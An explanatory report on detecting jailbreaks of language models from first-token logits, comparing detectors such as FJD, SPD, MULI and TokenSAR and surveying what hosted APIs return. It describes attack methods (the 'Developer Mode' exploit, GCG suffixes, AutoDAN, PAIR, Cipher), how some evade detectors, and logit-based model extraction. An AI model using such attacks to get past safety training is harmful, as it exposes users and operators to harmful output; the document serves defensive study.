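# Detecting jailbreaks from a classifier's outputs when a model's logits are unavailable

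## What are jailbreak detection, logits and distribution shift?

Jailbreak detection is the task of recognising attempts to make a language model produce output that its developers trained it to refuse. Large language models go through safety training before release, after which they refuse most requests for things like malware or bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past this training. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a typical jailbreak into a payload, the harmful request itself, and an exploit, the wording around it that leads the model to comply. One popular exploit of 2023 tells the chatbot to act as a version of itself with "Developer Mode" enabled and leaves a blank for the attacker's request. Software can also generate exploits. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), for instance, searches for a string of characters that makes the model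 comply when added to the end of a request.

The model under attack is the target model. A detector is a separate check on it, and it leaves the target model's weights alone.

### Where a detector acts

Suppose someone pastes the Developer Mode text, with a harmful question in the blank, into a company's customer-service chatbot. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts detectors by whether they step in before the target model (here, the chatbot) runs, while it runs, or after it has answered.

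An input detector checks only the prompt. The earliest ones measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. This catches the garbled suffixes that GCG produces, but the Developer Mode text is ordinary English and would probably pass. Later detectors use a model trained to recognise harmful or manipulative prompts, such as Meta's Prompt Guard or OpenAI's moderation classifier. They can still miss attacks like DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless.

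If the prompt gets through, the target model processes it and computes a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment that could begin its answer. A detector can then read the model's hidden states (the intermediate values of the computation), its gradients or its logits before the user receives anything. Wang and colleagues note that detectors that use hidden states or gradients typically need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. Logits are a partial exception, because a hosted service can return some of them with its answer.

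The last chance to detect a jailbreak is after the model has finished its answer. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, can read the prompt and the answer together, and a method called Self Defense asks a language model whether the answer is harmful. SmoothLLM makes many slightly altered copies of the prompt, collects an answer to each and takes a vote. These checks have the most evidence, but the user has to wait for them. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that SmoothLLM with ten copies took almost 20 seconds per prompt on the open model Llama 2. Their own detector, which reads the scores of the first few tokens, took 0.23 seconds.

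When any detector flags a suspected jailbreak, the system typically withholds the answer and sends a stock refusal. An attacker therefore has to defeat both the detector and the target model's own safety training.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use, perhaps 100,000 of them. At each position in the answer the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, the logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

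pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. At T = 1 the formula is the standard softmax. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, so sampled text varies more, and lowering it concentrates probability on the most likely token.

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a vocabulary of three tokens. The table shows the recalculated values along with the log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities).

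| | Logits | Probabilities, T = 1 | Log-probabilities, T = 1 | Probabilities, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 10, 9, 1 | 0.731, 0.269, 0.0001 | −0.313, −1.313, −9.313 | 0.618, 0.375, 0.007 |
| Prompt B | 10, 8, 8 | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | −0.240, −2.240, −2.240 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 |

For prompt A at T = 1, dividing every exponential by exp(10) leaves 1, 0.368 and 0.0001. These add up to 1.368, and 1 / 1.368 is 0.731.

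The gaps between A's log-probabilities are 1 and 8, the same as the gaps between its logits. This always holds at T = 1, because taking the logarithm of the softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit. Adding a constant to all the logits does not change the probabilities, so an operator who has the log-probability of every token is missing only a constant that has no effect on what the model writes.

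Temperature can change which of two prompts looks more suspicious. The detector that Chen and colleagues built flags a prompt when its first-token confidence, the probability of the most likely first token, is low. At T = 1, prompt A has lower confidence than prompt B (0.731 against 0.787). At T = 2, B has lower confidence than A (0.576 against 0.618). The order reverses because B has two equally likely second choices, which both gain probability as the distribution flattens, whereas A has only one likely alternative.

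### Two kinds of classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a set of classes. A language model fits this definition because it predicts the next token, and its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. In work on jailbreaks, though, "classifier" usually means a safety classifier, which scores a text for labels such as "jailbreak" or "safe".

Some safety classifiers have only two labels. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 sorts prompts into "benign" and "malicious", according to *Llama Guard Classifier*, a documentation page for the commercial toolkit OxideShield. *GLiGuard* uses more labels: it labels a text safe or unsafe and also checks it against a list of harms such as self-harm, hate and misinformation, several of which can apply at once. Scores for such a list usually come from a separate yes-or-no decision for each harm, so they need not add up to one and do not form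 a single probability distribution.

A safety classifier also has logits, one per label, and a two-label classifier can put them through the same softmax. If "malicious" gets a logit of 2 and "benign" a logit of 0, the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119. These probabilities describe the kind of text the classifier is given, while the target model's logits for the same prompt describe how its answer is likely to begin. A classifier might rate the Developer Mode prompt 0.881 malicious whether the target model is close to certain to start with "Sorry" or with "Sure". No formula converts the classifier's numbers into the target model's, or the reverse.

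Llama Guard falls between the two kinds because it is a language model that gives a safety verdict in words. It has a full vocabulary, but only the few tokens that spell out the verdict matter here.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Several detectors compare two probability distributions, for example the target model's output before and after a change to the prompt. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

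KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

If a model's answer can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry", the probabilities might be P = (0.9, 0.1) for the original prompt and Q = (0.6, 0.4) after someone edits it. The divergence from P to Q is then 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4), which is 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.226. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order, and from Q to P it is 0.311. If Q gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under P, the divergence from P to Q is infinite, which can cause trouble when an operator has only part of a distribution.

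### Error rates and AUC

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold beyond which the system treats a prompt as an attack. The true-positive rate is the share of jailbreaks that the detector flags at that threshold, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags by mistake. Candogan and colleagues tested their detector on 400 ordinary instructions per model. Its false-positive rate was 0.25% (one prompt) with Llama 2 as the target and 12.5% (50 prompts) with Vicuna, another open model.

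Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both the true-positive and the false-positive rate. Plotting one rate against the other at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC (also called AUROC). The AUC is also the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen jailbreak as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign prompt. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC averages over all thresholds, so it does not show how a detector performs at the one threshold an operator uses. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a detector with a high AUC caught few attacks of a particular type when false alarms were strictly limited.

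An AUC far below 0.5 means that a score separates jailbreaks from benign prompts but ranks them in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues expected jailbreaks to lower first-token confidence, but AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, raised it above the level of benign prompts on Vicuna. Without the extra instruction that their full method adds to the prompt, first-token confidence had an AUC against AutoDAN of 0.17 on the smaller Vicuna model and 0.05 on the larger. Against Cipher, an attack that puts the request in code, perplexity had an AUC below 0.03 on all six models they tested, because Cipher's fixed format makes its prompts more predictable than benign ones.

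Flach (2007) points out in *UAI’07 tutorial on ROC analysis* that inverting the predictions of a worse-than-random classifier makes it better than random, so an AUC of 0.05 becomes 0.95. But whether to invert the predictions can depend on the attack. On the smaller Vicuna model, first-token confidence had an AUC of 0.80 against Cipher, and reversing the rule to catch AutoDAN would lower that to 0.20. Reversal helps only if the signal points the same way for all likely attacks, and the operator does not know in advance which attacks those will be.

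### Two meanings of "distribution shift"

The literature on jailbreaks uses "distribution shift" for two different things.

In the first sense, more clearly called per-prompt shift, the distribution is the set of output probabilities that a model gives for a single prompt. Candogan and colleagues plotted the first-token logits for the sentence "Tell me how to build a bomb" with and without a GCG suffix, and described the distribution as shifted after the attack. They also found that a benign prompt usually produces one or two strong candidates for the first token, and that an attack increases the number of plausible candidates. The documentation of OxideShield's *JailbreakDetectionGuard* also uses "output distribution shift" in this sense, to describe the change when the software puts a phrase such as "Sure, here is" in front of a prompt.

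In the second sense, traffic shift, the distribution is the mix of prompts that a system receives, which changes as users and attackers change their habits. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. Its false-negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months as new jailbreaks appeared. Their formal definition allows the mix of prompts to change over time but keeps the correct label for each prompt fixed, and it does not involve the target model's output probabilities. Benign traffic also shifts, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on curated instructions often produced more false alarms than intended on prompts from real users.

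Per-prompt shift and traffic shift can each happen without the other. One jailbreak among a million routine questions may cause a large per-prompt shift but leave the overall traffic unchanged. Homework questions at the start of the school year may shift a chatbot's traffic without any attack. Measuring per-prompt shift requires the output probabilities for that prompt, whereas traffic shift is visible only across many prompts, though something as coarse as the daily share of flagged prompts may be enough to reveal it. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* that a detector that judges prompts one at a time does not track whether the stream as a whole has shifted.

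### What the operator can see

An operator who runs an open model on their own machines can read every logit. Many applications send their prompts to a model that another company hosts, so the operator sees only what that company returns. The closed GPT models that Candogan and colleagues tested returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. Other services return only text. Hosted detectors can also return little detail. For example, the rule described in SUPERWISE's *Jailbreak detection* returns "true" if a prompt passes and "false" if it does not, which doesn't distinguish a borderline case from a blatant one.

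In the three-token example, prompts A and B have the same most likely token, so a model that always writes its most likely token would begin both answers with the same word. An operator who receives only the text cannot tell whether the model's confidence was 0.731 or 0.787.

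## What do detectors read from a model's logits?

Published detectors differ in how much of a target model's logits they use. Free Jailbreak Detection uses one probability from the first position of the answer, and Single-Pass Detection uses 250 numbers from the first five positions. MULI uses the logits for the whole vocabulary at the first position. A detector based on the TokenSAR score uses the probabilities of the first ten tokens the model writes.

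### Free Jailbreak Detection

Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD) is the detector that Chen and colleagues built on first-token confidence. It works in four steps:

1. Put a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", in front of the user's prompt.
2. Run the target model and divide the first-token logits by a temperature.
3. Apply the softmax and take the largest probability.
4. Flag the prompt if this probability is below a threshold. Otherwise, let the model finish its answer.

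FJD adds little computing time because the model has to compute these logits anyway. Llama 2 took 394 seconds on a set of benign prompts without FJD and 396 seconds with it. But the instruction stays in the prompt, so it can change the answer the user gets. On two automatic tests of answer quality, the instruction raised one score from 9.4 to 19.6 and lowered the other from 0.5 to 0.4.

The temperature in step 2 applies only to the detector's calculation, so the model can generate its answer at a different temperature. Chen and colleagues added this step because some models, including Llama 2, can give their first token a probability close to 1 for both jailbreaks and benign prompts.

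In their three-token example, prompt A (logits 10, 9 and 1) and prompt B (10, 8 and 8) swap places in the confidence ranking between temperatures of 1 and 2. To find where, write u for exp(−1/T). A's confidence is 1 / (1 + u + u⁹) and B's is 1 / (1 + 2u²). The two are equal when 1 + u⁸ = 2u, which gives u ≈ 0.502 and T ≈ 1.45. Below that temperature A has lower confidence and looks more suspicious, and above it B does.

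The logits alone do not show whether a temperature above or below 1.45 is better for catching jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on training data and kept the one that worked best, so even FJD needs some labelled examples. They found that a small training set gave similar temperatures and that small changes in temperature made little difference.

They tested FJD on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, all open models. The jailbreaks used harmful requests from AdvBench, a list of 520 such requests, and an equal number of benign prompts came from public datasets. Across the six models, FJD's AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 against AutoDAN and from 0.82 to 0.99 against Cipher. The table shows how much the instruction and the temperature each contributed on the smaller models.

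| Attack and target model | Neither | Temperature only | Instruction only | Both (FJD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, Llama 2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| AutoDAN, Guanaco | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Cipher, Llama 2 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Cipher, Vicuna | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Cipher, Guanaco | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

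Most of the improvement comes from the instruction. On Vicuna under AutoDAN, where raw confidence does worse than chance, the instruction alone raises the AUC from 0.16 to 0.79. The temperature makes a large difference only for Cipher on Vicuna, and even there it makes almost none once the instruction is added.

A detector with an AUC of 0.80 still makes many mistakes. At the threshold Chen and colleagues report for AutoDAN on the smaller Vicuna, FJD caught 68% of the jailbreaks and flagged 23% of the benign prompts. On the smaller Llama 2, it caught 93% of the jailbreaks and flagged 13% of the benign prompts.

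The instruction can also make detection worse. Against AdvPrompter, an attack in which one language model writes readable jailbreaks for another, adding the instruction lowered the detection AUC on the larger Vicuna from 0.90 to 0.72. The wording seems to matter less than one might expect. On Llama 2, "Let's think step by step" worked about as well against AutoDAN as a sentence asking for a safe response.

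Chen and colleagues also replaced the written instruction with a learned one, a set of numbers fed to the model in place of words. They trained it to make the first-token distribution concentrated for benign prompts and flat for jailbreaks. Trained on GCG and AutoDAN attacks, the learned instruction raised the AUC on the smaller Vicuna to 0.997 against AutoDAN and to 0.93 against Cipher, which it had not been trained on. This version needs labelled attacks and direct access to the model's inputs.

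FJD is much less reliable against an attacker who has full knowledge of both the detector and the target model.

### Single-Pass Detection

FJD keeps only the largest probability. For each of the first five tokens of the answer, Candogan and colleagues' Single-Pass Detection (SPD) takes the 50 most likely candidates and records the negative logarithm of each one's probability. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0.69, and a probability of 0.001 becomes 6.91. This produces a table of five rows and 50 columns. The probabilities come from a softmax over the whole vocabulary, so each row also determines how much probability lies outside the top 50.

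A support vector machine then classifies the table as an attack or benign. This standard method learns a boundary, here a curved one, between two groups of labelled examples.

Candogan and colleagues used four kinds of attack: GCG; AutoDAN; PAIR, in which an attacking language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works; and PAP, which uses persuasion. The data included only attacks that Llama Guard judged successful against their targets. The benign prompts were everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and factual questions from QNLI.

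| Target model | Prompts | Training examples | Test examples | Flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | GCG | 100 | 800 | 99.75% |
| | AutoDAN | 100 | 300 | 100% |
| | AlpacaEval (benign) | 200 | 400 | 0.25% |
| | QNLI (benign) | 200 | 2,000 | 0% |
| Vicuna (13B) | GCG | 200 | 300 | 99% |
| | AutoDAN | 200 | 400 | 95.75% |
| | PAIR | 185 | 150 | 79.3% |
| | PAP | 5 | 25 | 84% |
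| | AlpacaEval (benign) | 200 | 400 | 12.5% |
| | QNLI (benign) | 200 | 2,000 | 11.65% |

The results for Llama 2 are nearly perfect, but they cover only GCG and AutoDAN because PAIR and PAP produced too few successful attacks on that model. The PAP figure for Vicuna is based on 25 prompts.

SPD's main weakness is that it needs labelled examples of attacks similar to the ones it has to catch. When Candogan and colleagues trained it for Vicuna on GCG alone, it caught 98% of GCG attacks and no AutoDAN attacks. When they trained it on AutoDAN alone, it caught 98.5% of AutoDAN attacks and no GCG attacks. Detection does carry over between similar attacks, and a version trained only on PAIR caught 84% of PAP prompts. Retraining takes a few seconds, according to Candogan and colleagues, but the operator first has to discover the new kind of attack and collect examples of it, and SPD may miss the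 attack in the meantime.

SPD's false positive rate can also depend on the benign examples in its training data. With Vicuna as the target, SPD flagged 67.6% of a set of benign coding prompts when its training data contained no coding. Adding 200 coding examples cut this to 8.6%. With Llama 2 as the target, SPD flagged only 0.2% of the same prompts without any extra training.

Candogan and colleagues chose five positions and 50 candidates based on experiments on Vicuna. SPD caught noticeably fewer attacks with fewer than 20 candidates per position, and using more than five positions did not necessarily help. Even 50 candidates omit some useful information. When the researchers gave the same kind of classifier Vicuna's hidden states instead, the false-positive rate dropped to 0.25% on AlpacaEval and zero on QNLI, although detection of PAP fell to 64%.

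### MULI

MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection), a 2024 method, detects signs that the target model might refuse. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues found that tokens which usually begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Cannot", get higher logits for toxic prompts than for benign ones. This can happen even when the model complies. In a small test with 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts, the logit for "Sorry" alone classified 81% of them correctly at the best threshold.

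The full method uses every token in the vocabulary. It converts each first-token probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and rescales the result using averages from the training data. It then multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds the results. This is logistic regression, and MULI uses a sparse version, which penalises large weights so that most tokens have weights at or near zero.

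The log-odds matter because much of the signal is in tokens the model is very unlikely to choose. Suppose "Cannot" has a probability of 0.0001 for one prompt and 0.01 for another. The probability rises by less than 0.01, but the log-odds rise from −9.2 to −4.6. When Hu and colleagues trained MULI on plain probabilities instead of log-odds, the share of toxic prompts it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 81% to 1%.

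The test data for MULI came from ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, and contained 4,721 benign and 362 toxic prompts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about five benign prompts wrongly flagged, MULI with Llama 2 caught 42.5% of the toxic prompts and Llama Guard caught 5.25%. MULI's figure fell to 33.4% when it was trained on a different collection of conversations.

These numbers are weak evidence about jailbreaks, because only 91 of the 362 toxic prompts were jailbreaks. The rest were harmful requests without any trick. Hu and colleagues also say they have not tested adversarial attacks.

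MULI and FJD can disagree about a plain harmful request. If the model is nearly certain to begin with "Sorry", its first-token confidence is high, so FJD doesn't flag the prompt, but MULI probably would. FJD's result may be good enough for jailbreak detection, since the model is going to refuse anyway.

### TokenSAR

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, let the model write ten tokens and measure how uncertain it was about them. They use a score called TokenSAR, which other researchers designed to detect made-up answers:

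TokenSAR = Σᵢ wᵢ × (−ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token it wrote, and wᵢ is a weight for that token's importance. The detector finds the importance by deleting the token and using a separate model to measure how much the meaning of the sentence changes. It then rescales the weights so they add up to one.

For example, an answer might have two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, whose negative logarithms are 0.105 and 1.204. The score is the weighted sum of these two values, with weights that add up to 1. If the less likely token carries most of the meaning and has a weight of 0.8, the score is 0.984. If it is a filler word with a weight of 0.2, the score is 0.325. The detector flags a prompt when the score is above a threshold.

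The calculation needs only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, which is less than FJD, SPD or MULI requires. However, it can't run until the model has written ten tokens, and it needs a second model to judge importance.

Rubenbauer and colleagues expected only jailbreaks to score high. Benign prompts should score low because the model answers them readily, and plain harmful requests should score low because it has learned to refuse them. They tested this on versions of Llama, Vicuna, Falcon, DeepSeek and Mistral, first with 50 harmful requests and 50 benign prompts, and then with 200 benign, 200 harmful and 200 jailbreak prompts. They report that jailbreaks scored clearly higher than the other two groups, but that the method has limits on some models.

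The jailbreaks came from a tool called h4rm3l, which alters a request in several ways, for example by inserting random colour words. These alterations could make a model less certain regardless of the request. Applying them to harmless prompts would show how much of the effect comes from the odd wording. The range of attacks was also narrow. One combination of alterations was used for most models, but it had little effect on Llama 2 or Falcon. A second combination worked on Llama 2 but not on Falcon.

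### Why would a jailbreak disturb the first tokens?

Chen and colleagues explain FJD in terms of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the different parts of its input. They argue that a jailbreak takes up so much of the model's attention that the added instruction has little influence. A benign prompt takes up less, so the instruction has more influence and the model's first-token confidence rises more.

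To check this, they estimated how much each input token contributed to the first token of Vicuna's answer. The instruction contributed more for benign prompts than for jailbreaks, as they expected. The gap was smaller for the first five or ten tokens of the answer.

Part of this gap may come from the length of the prompts. Chen and colleagues multiply the instruction's share of the total contribution by √((m + q) / m), where m is the number of tokens in the instruction and q the number in the prompt. If every token contributed equally, the share would be m / (m + q) and the corrected score would be √(m / (m + q)), which still falls as the prompt gets longer. A six-token instruction would score 0.45 in front of a 24-token question and 0.10 in front of a 594-token jailbreak. AutoDAN prompts can be several hundred words long, so they would score low even if their tokens contributed no more than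 the instruction's. Comparing prompts of equal length would show whether length explains part of the gap.

The attention argument also fits the effect of the instruction better than it fits the raw signal. AutoDAN raises first-token confidence on Vicuna, so jailbreaks do not always leave the model less certain.

Chen and colleagues also offer a second explanation, that safety training leaves some probability of refusing even when a jailbreak succeeds. The first token's probability is then split between openings like "Sure" and openings like "Sorry". This agrees with Hu and colleagues' findings on refusal tokens and with Candogan and colleagues' observation that attacks leave more plausible candidates for the first token.

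It may also help explain the reversal on Vicuna. Many jailbreaks dictate how the answer should begin, and a model that obeys will be confident about its first token. Similarly, when Candogan and colleagues told Vicuna to start its answers to harmless prompts with "Sure, here is", SPD's false-positive rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%, because the output looked even less like an attack's. In tests by Chen and colleagues, first-token confidence without the instruction detected one handwritten attack that dictates the opening with an AUC of 0.03 on the smaller Vicuna and 0.97 on the smaller Llama 2. Perhaps Llama 2 still assigned some probability to refusing and Vicuna did not. This is a guess, and the smaller Guanaco's AUC of 0.98 on the same attack does not obviously fit it.

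Jailbreaks are also unusual text, and a model may be less certain about any text that differs from its training data. If so, detectors would probably also flag unusual but harmless prompts.

Candogan and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why logits drop after attacks like GCG, which search for a prompt that makes a particular first token, such as "Sure", more likely. The search tries to reduce −ln p, where p is the probability of "Sure". The derivative of −ln p with respect to the logit for "Sure" is p − 1, which is negative. With respect to any other token's logit, it is that token's probability, which is positive. Reducing −ln p therefore pushes the logit for "Sure" up and all the others down. This fits the drop in logits that they observed after an attack. But if the search fully succeeded, "Sure" would have a probability near 1 and there would be fewer plausible first tokens,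 whereas they found more. They present the argument as intuition rather than proof, and they saw the same pattern with attacks that do not use derivatives.

They also tested whether an attack could succeed without disturbing the output. They required GCG to keep the output distribution close, in KL divergence, to the average for benign prompts. On Llama 2, the ordinary attack usually succeeded within 20 to 300 steps, while the modified attack never succeeded within 500 steps. The disturbance therefore seems hard to avoid, at least for this attack on this model.

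But the size of the disturbance alone cannot identify an attack. Ordinary GCG prompts had a KL divergence of 0.2 to 0.5 from the benign average, while individual benign prompts ranged from 0.03 to 0.62. A detector that measured only this distance would confuse many attacks with benign prompts, which is a good reason for SPD to learn from the whole table of probabilities.

### Differences between target models

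SPD works much better on Llama 2 than on Vicuna, and FJD usually does too. MULI shows the same pattern over a wider range of models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on ToxicChat, it caught 46% of toxic prompts with the larger Llama 2, 33% with the smaller Vicuna and 9% with GPT-2, an early model without safety training. Hu and colleagues found that MULI generally did better on models that were harder to jailbreak. These detectors may therefore work worst on the models that most need them.

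Changes to a single model can matter as much. Operators often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, which is called quantisation. In the same test, MULI caught 44% of toxic prompts with the smaller Llama 2 and 18% with a quantised version of it.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models released in 2023. Candogan and colleagues argue that SPD needs less training data on newer, better-aligned models. With 34 attacks in its training set, SPD caught 49 of 50 GCG attacks and 17 of 20 PAIR attacks on Llama 3, with a false-positive rate of about 2%. MULI caught fewer toxic prompts with the newer Llama 3 (29%) than with the smaller Llama 2 (44%). Operators would have to retest any of these detectors on the exact model they run.

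## What do model and moderation APIs return instead of logits?

An operator testing these detectors on a hosted model must use its API (application programming interface), which may not return the numbers the detectors need. In November 2026, OpenAI's most capable models did not return token probabilities, and Google had stopped returning them for its Gemini 3 models.

### Levels of access

The table runs from the most informative output to the least.

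| What the API returns | What an operator can do with it |
|---|---|
| All logits | Run FJD, SPD or MULI in full |
| All probabilities | The same, since only an irrelevant constant is missing |
| Top-k log-probabilities (those of the k likeliest tokens) | Calculate first-token confidence at a temperature of 1, and fill in part of SPD's table |
| Sampled text | Check the answer itself, or ask repeatedly and compare answers |
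| A classifier score | Rank prompts by suspicion and choose a threshold |
| A coarse grade, such as "low" or "high" | Choose among a few fixed thresholds |
| A yes-or-no flag | Accept or override the service's decision |
| A block with no score | Count the requests that failed |

The outputs in the last four rows usually come from a separate safety classifier, not from the target model's logits. An operator can have outputs from both parts of the table, such as sampled text from the target model and a score from a classifier.

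### Language models

OpenAI's newer models have a "reasoning effort" setting, which controls how much hidden text the model writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove log-probability settings from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject it, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. These four models therefore return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", which implies that they can return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off.

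Support for log probabilities also varied among earlier models, according to users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One user found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five candidates per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one, and requests for two or more caused a server error. Another user later got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4 and an error from GPT-5.4 mini.

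Whether a model returns log-probabilities can also depend on the format of the answer. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, a user reported that GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probabilities for a short reply but none when the request used structured outputs, a setting that forces the answer into a fixed format. GPT-4.1 returned them in both cases. However, a user in *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response* found that they were sometimes missing from GPT-4.1's ordinary answers.

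OpenAI may have fixed some of these faults since, but a detector still needs a rule for prompts where the API returns no number. If it treats a missing value as "no alarm", it can let a jailbreak through.

Anthropic runs a compatibility layer that lets developers use Claude models with code written for OpenAI's API. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability settings as ignored and the matching response field as always empty. The layer ignores most unsupported settings without an error, so a developer who doesn't check the response might not notice the missing log probabilities. An earlier version of the page from November 2025, *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, has the same entries.

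In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that log-probabilities had stopped working overnight for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

Another user, J_Kvt, asked whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. A reply that appears to come from Google staff said this was working as intended and confirmed that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them in J_Kvt's tests, but a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had lost them on Gemini 2.5 too.

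An API that supports log-probabilities may still limit how often an operator can request them. A user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached Google's daily limit after three requests. A detector that has to check every prompt could not work under such a limit.

Companies that host open models decide what their APIs return, so the same model may come with log-probabilities from one host and only text from another. An operator can avoid this problem by running the model directly.

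### Safety services

OpenAI's moderation service returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. None of the categories is "jailbreak". The closest is probably "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts. The service therefore checks for the harmful content in a jailbreak rather than the jailbreak technique, so the Developer Mode text with a harmless question in the blank would probably score low.

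The scores can accompany the target model's answer, with one set for the prompt and another for the answer. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If the application streams the answer, displaying the text as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the model has finished, so the operator would have to hold the text back until then to block it before users see it.

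Accuracy varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for "illicit" and 0.637 for threatening harassment. This measure is high when a classifier catches most texts in a category without flagging many others. These tests date from the model's release in September 2024 and do not measure jailbreak detection.

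SusFactor, a service from the AI security project 0DIN, gives each prompt a single score for jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions meant to override those of the application's developer). According to 0DIN's API documentation, the score ranges from 0 to 1, and the service marks a prompt as suspicious at 0.5 or above. Operators can apply a different threshold to the score.

Other commercial services gave less detail in 2025. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails graded its confidence that a prompt was an attack as none, low, medium or high, and Google's Model Armor also used a few confidence levels. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields returned only whether it had detected an attack.

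Some classifiers give the operator no score. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers that check for cyber and biological misuse while the model writes. They can block a request or pause the answer for several seconds, and they sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

### Why providers withhold probabilities

One reason APIs withhold logits is that they can reveal part of the model. A language model calculates its logits by multiplying a list of hidden values by a fixed table of weights, its final layer. The list might have a few thousand values and the vocabulary 100,000 tokens, each with its own logit, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

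Suppose a tiny model has two hidden values, a and b, and a vocabulary of three tokens with logits a, b and a + b. Someone who collects the logits for many prompts will see that the third is always the sum of the other two. This shows that the model has two independent hidden values and how the final layer combines them.

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, and separately Matthew Finlayson and colleagues, showed that the same idea works on commercial models. Both groups estimated the number of hidden values, and Carlini's group also recovered the final layer of some smaller models, up to a change of coordinates, but not the rest of those models. Top-k log-probabilities were enough if the API also let users raise the scores of chosen tokens, because users could then bring any token into the top k. Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores that setting too.

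Providers may also want to prevent distillation, the training of a cheaper model to imitate a more capable one. Probabilities make distillation easier because they show other words the model could have chosen as well as the ones it did. OpenAI gives distillation as a reason for restricting the reuse of hidden reasoning, but does not say the same about log-probabilities.

Log-probabilities can also help attackers. An attacker who changes one word of a prompt can see whether "Sure" has become a more likely opening, even if the model still refuses. With text alone, the attacker often sees the same refusal before and after the change. An operator who shows users a detector's exact score gives attackers similar feedback.

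The reply on Google's forum gives no reason for the withdrawal, so it is unclear which of these concerns mattered most.

### Why a returned number can mislead

A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. 0DIN describes its score as the probability that a prompt is an attack. OpenAI describes its moderation scores as the model's confidence, and in an older version of its documentation it warned that they "should not be interpreted as probabilities" (quoted by a user in *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*). So a score of 0.7 may mean quite different things on different services.

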